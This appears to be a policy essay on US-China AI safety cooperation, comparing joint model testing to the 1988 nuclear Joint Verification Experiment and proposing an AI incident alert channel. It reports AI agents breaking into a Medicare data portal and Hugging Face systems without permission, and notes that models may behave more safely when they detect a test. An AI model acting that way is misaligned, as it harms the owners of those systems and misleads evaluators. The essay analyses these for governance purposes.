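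The United States is still a member of the network but did not take part in the agent exercise, and Vij and colleagues don't list it among the participants in the language exercise. China has never been a member, but its government-backed testers have moved toward similar work. Concordia AI reported that CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse malicious tasks. The network had found a similar contrast between chatbots and agents.

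If both groups are finding the same weakness separately, they could save effort by comparing methods. China could do this without joining the network. Australia, a member, agreed with China in November 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to 聯合新聞網. Australian testers could use the dialogue to propose that CAICT run the fraud tasks, which come mostly from public test sets, on an open-weight model that the network has already tested.

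### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet scientists had to solve a similar measurement problem in 1988. In 1974, their governments had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty had still not entered into force, largely because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion.

The Soviet Union preferred to use earthquake detectors far from the test site. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with a formula:

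magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

The value of *b* is roughly 0.75, but *a* depends on the local rock. The hard rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the signal better than the rock in Nevada. If that added 0.3 to the magnitude, a formula based on Nevada would overstate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 120-kiloton Soviet test would then look like an illegal 300-kiloton test.

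The United States preferred a method that required access to the site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave from the explosion crushed the cable from the bottom up. They measured how fast the cable got shorter to calculate the speed of the shock wave and then the yield.

In the experiment, teams from both countries measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both sides could then use the directly measured yields to correct the seismic formula. In 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that allowed both methods and let the host country fit a device to block signals unrelated to the yield, so that the cable couldn't reveal the bomb's design. The treaty entered into force that December.

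Open-weight models could serve the same purpose as those two explosions by giving American and Chinese institutes a shared reference for their private test scores. The institutes could compare digital fingerprints of the model files to confirm they were testing identical copies.

The comparison has limits. A model may act more safely when it detects a test, but measuring a bomb's yield doesn't change it. Yield is also a physical quantity with an agreed unit, while judgements of safety depend partly on who makes them. And by 1988 both governments wanted the treaty to work. A successful joint test of AI models would remove a technical obstacle to an agreement, but it couldn't make either government want one.

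### Official talks between the United States and China

At the first official talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides held no second session in the eight months before President Biden left office, so the new administration's lack of interest can't be the only reason the talks stalled. The one clear result was the November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

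The talks restarted after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They took about 18 weeks to begin.

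Officials who negotiate tariffs also took on AI safety when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he gave no details (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's Commerce Ministry called this round the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

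President Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump made clear he didn't want to share much, saying the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up".

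Bessent sounded more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to publicly proposing technical cooperation. But an exchange of practices could range from a slide presentation to a joint test, and Bessent didn't say which he meant.

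Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. ("SI", for "superintelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. The agreement is still more a shared sentiment than a rule because, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out, the Americans haven't explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

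On testing and incidents, the summit seems to have produced only a promise of more cooperation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the AI dialogue, according to UDN. By early December neither government appeared to have published any results, and it was unclear from public sources whether the session had taken place. An organiser planning a project should therefore not assume that an official testing exchange exists. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

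### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It began in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China presented the proposal mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI.

The organisation could help countries without a testing institute, most of which have no seat in the institutes' network. It is much less promising as a meeting place for the two rivals. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his government had already called the UN's new scientific panel on AI an overreach. An American laboratory that joined a project under the organisation's name might therefore face political trouble at home, even if the research were harmless. Partners could instead do the same work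 under a bilateral agreement or through Singapore.

### Political objections and replies

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects that the two countries do not trust each other and cannot verify what the other does. This is a serious problem for any agreement to limit AI development, because a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead. It matters much less for an exchange of testing methods, because the recipient can try a method on its own models to see whether it works. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, similarly thinks incident alerts require both sides to recognise shared weaknesses but not to trust each other first.

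American officials also accuse Chinese companies of stealing from American models through distillation. On 8 September 2026 three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "malicious campaigns" that the Chinese government probably knew about. China called this groundless. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China also accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI.

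The accusation is a good reason to limit access to private models, but not to reject all joint testing. The agent exercise produced about 1,400 records per model, from 156 tasks in nine languages. That is too few to copy a model's general abilities, though a small, well-chosen set of answers can teach a narrower skill. Testing open-weight models adds little risk, since anyone can already collect as many of their answers as they want.

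Another worry is that China will offer safety promises in exchange for chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the United States should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. Safety takes sustained effort, and a government that agreed to it only as a concession would probably do it badly. Neither side seems to have publicly proposed such a trade, but the risk is higher than necessary because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks and Bessent's department helped draft the latest chip restrictions. Separate meetings led by technical agencies would make it easier to keep safety and chips apart.

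Beijing fears the opposite, that safety is a pretext for holding China back. Amodei's September 2026 essay gave that fear some grounds. He called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for keeping the restrictions on chip sales. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by AI Safety in China, wrote that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments defined by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models and scientific exchange.

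American negotiators can't fully answer this objection while their government keeps adding restrictions. On 4 December a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. But the organiser of a particular project can at least avoid confirming the suspicion. Both sides should write and run the test, and it should include models from both countries.

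The two countries also disagree about which risks are urgent, though the divisions within each are just as wide. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters most and that restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the same forum that AI had already begun to improve itself, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. In the United States, Amodei wants a slowdown, while Trump calls the technology "almost completely good".

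Governments don't need to agree on how soon people might lose control of AI before they cooperate. Someone who thinks that is decades away may still want to stop criminals from using AI to break into banks. At the Hong Kong forum, experts who rejected a slowdown still favoured working with the United States on safety. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

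### Safety in parallel and narrow talks

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did. The two would also exchange methods for detecting dangerous capabilities and warnings about new threats. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He argues that Americans know more about technical research on severe risks, while Chinese regulators have more experience with compulsory registration and testing.

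He also expects talks to show how seriously each side takes a danger. An official who says a laboratory tests for loss of control should be able to explain how it tests and what went wrong in earlier attempts. Vague answers suggest that nobody has done the work, though even good answers don't prove that the government will act. Learning this would be useful even without trust, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards are likely to assume it has none.

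Sheehan suggests sharing a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sound, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A 25% drop in fraud might matter less to a government than a 2% improvement in hacking, so negotiators need to ask what each change would let someone do.

Several Chinese scholars also want to start with narrow talks. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends technical exchanges on evaluation, shared terms, exercises based on imagined crises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Narrow talks make it easier to bring the right experts and to notice when progress has stalled. They are also more likely to survive a quarrel about something else, although the end of the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in 1999 shows that this is far from certain.

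The weakness of both proposals is that they do not address the race itself. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough. A better test won't help if a laboratory skips it for fear of losing its lead. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests a next step that is still fairly modest, which is for the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong.

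### Testing the incident channel on the Medicare breach

The incident channel is the most specific measure the two governments have agreed on, but the public still doesn't know who will staff it or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A case in Australia shows why these details matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

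Suppose that the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry.

OpenAI would have to tell the American government before that government could tell anyone else. A channel between governments would not speed up this first step, which can easily be the slowest. Even Australia, a close American ally, waited about three months. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, notes that the arrangement leaves out companies. Each country therefore needs its own rule, such as one giving a company 24 hours to inform its government and the government another 24 to send the alert.

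The current talks run through the US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier, but neither can interpret server logs in an emergency. A better contact for incident warnings in China might be CNCERT, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, with a cybersecurity agency as its American counterpart. Political leaders would need to be told at the same time, because they might order retaliation. Earlier hotlines have failed to connect officials in a crisis. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

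The table applies three possible threshold rules to the Medicare case and to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents.

| Rule for sending an alert | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The incident caused serious damage | No | Unclear |
| An agent entered a government system without permission | Yes | No |
| An agent entered any outside system without permission | Yes | Yes |

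A rule based on damage would have missed the Medicare breach. California's 2025 frontier AI law, which gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents, has a similar gap because it defines these incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The broadest rule catches both cases but might produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them. A reasonable compromise would be an immediate alert for government systems and critical infrastructure, and a monthly list of everything else.

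Chinese negotiators seem to have similar ideas. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November talks to cover how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a country fails to do so. The last point will probably be the hardest to agree on, because neither government is likely to accept penalties set by the other.

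The Chinese ministry would want evidence that the break-in was an accident. OpenAI could provide the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, which the ministry could compare with its own server logs. If the times and commands matched, the two sides would have independent measurements of the same event, much as in 1988. This would confirm what the agent did, but it would not rule out that someone had secretly told it to do so. Companies could make their records harder to fake by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a third party, so that any later changes could be detected. They would need to share only the records that concerned the victim's systems.

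An alert is also evidence that a break-in was accidental, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably each country reports accidents. Suppose the victim initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a break-in was deliberate, and that an attacker would send a false "accident" alert 10% of the time.

| Share of real accidents reported promptly | Chance of an attack after an alert | Chance of an attack after silence |
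|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 69% |
| 20% | 11% | 22% |

An alert is very reassuring if the sender usually reports accidents. If the sender rarely does, neither an alert nor silence is much evidence of whether an incident was an accident. The figures are invented, but they show a danger in setting up a channel before companies are required to report accidents. Once a government is known for prompt alerts, an accident that a company does not report for three months will look like an attack.

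The two governments could find many of these problems with a drill, which would fit Xiao's proposal for joint crisis exercises. Without warning and outside office hours, each side would receive an invented log of a break-in at a hospital or power company. The organisers would record how long someone who understood the log took to reply, and whether both sides classified the incident the same way.
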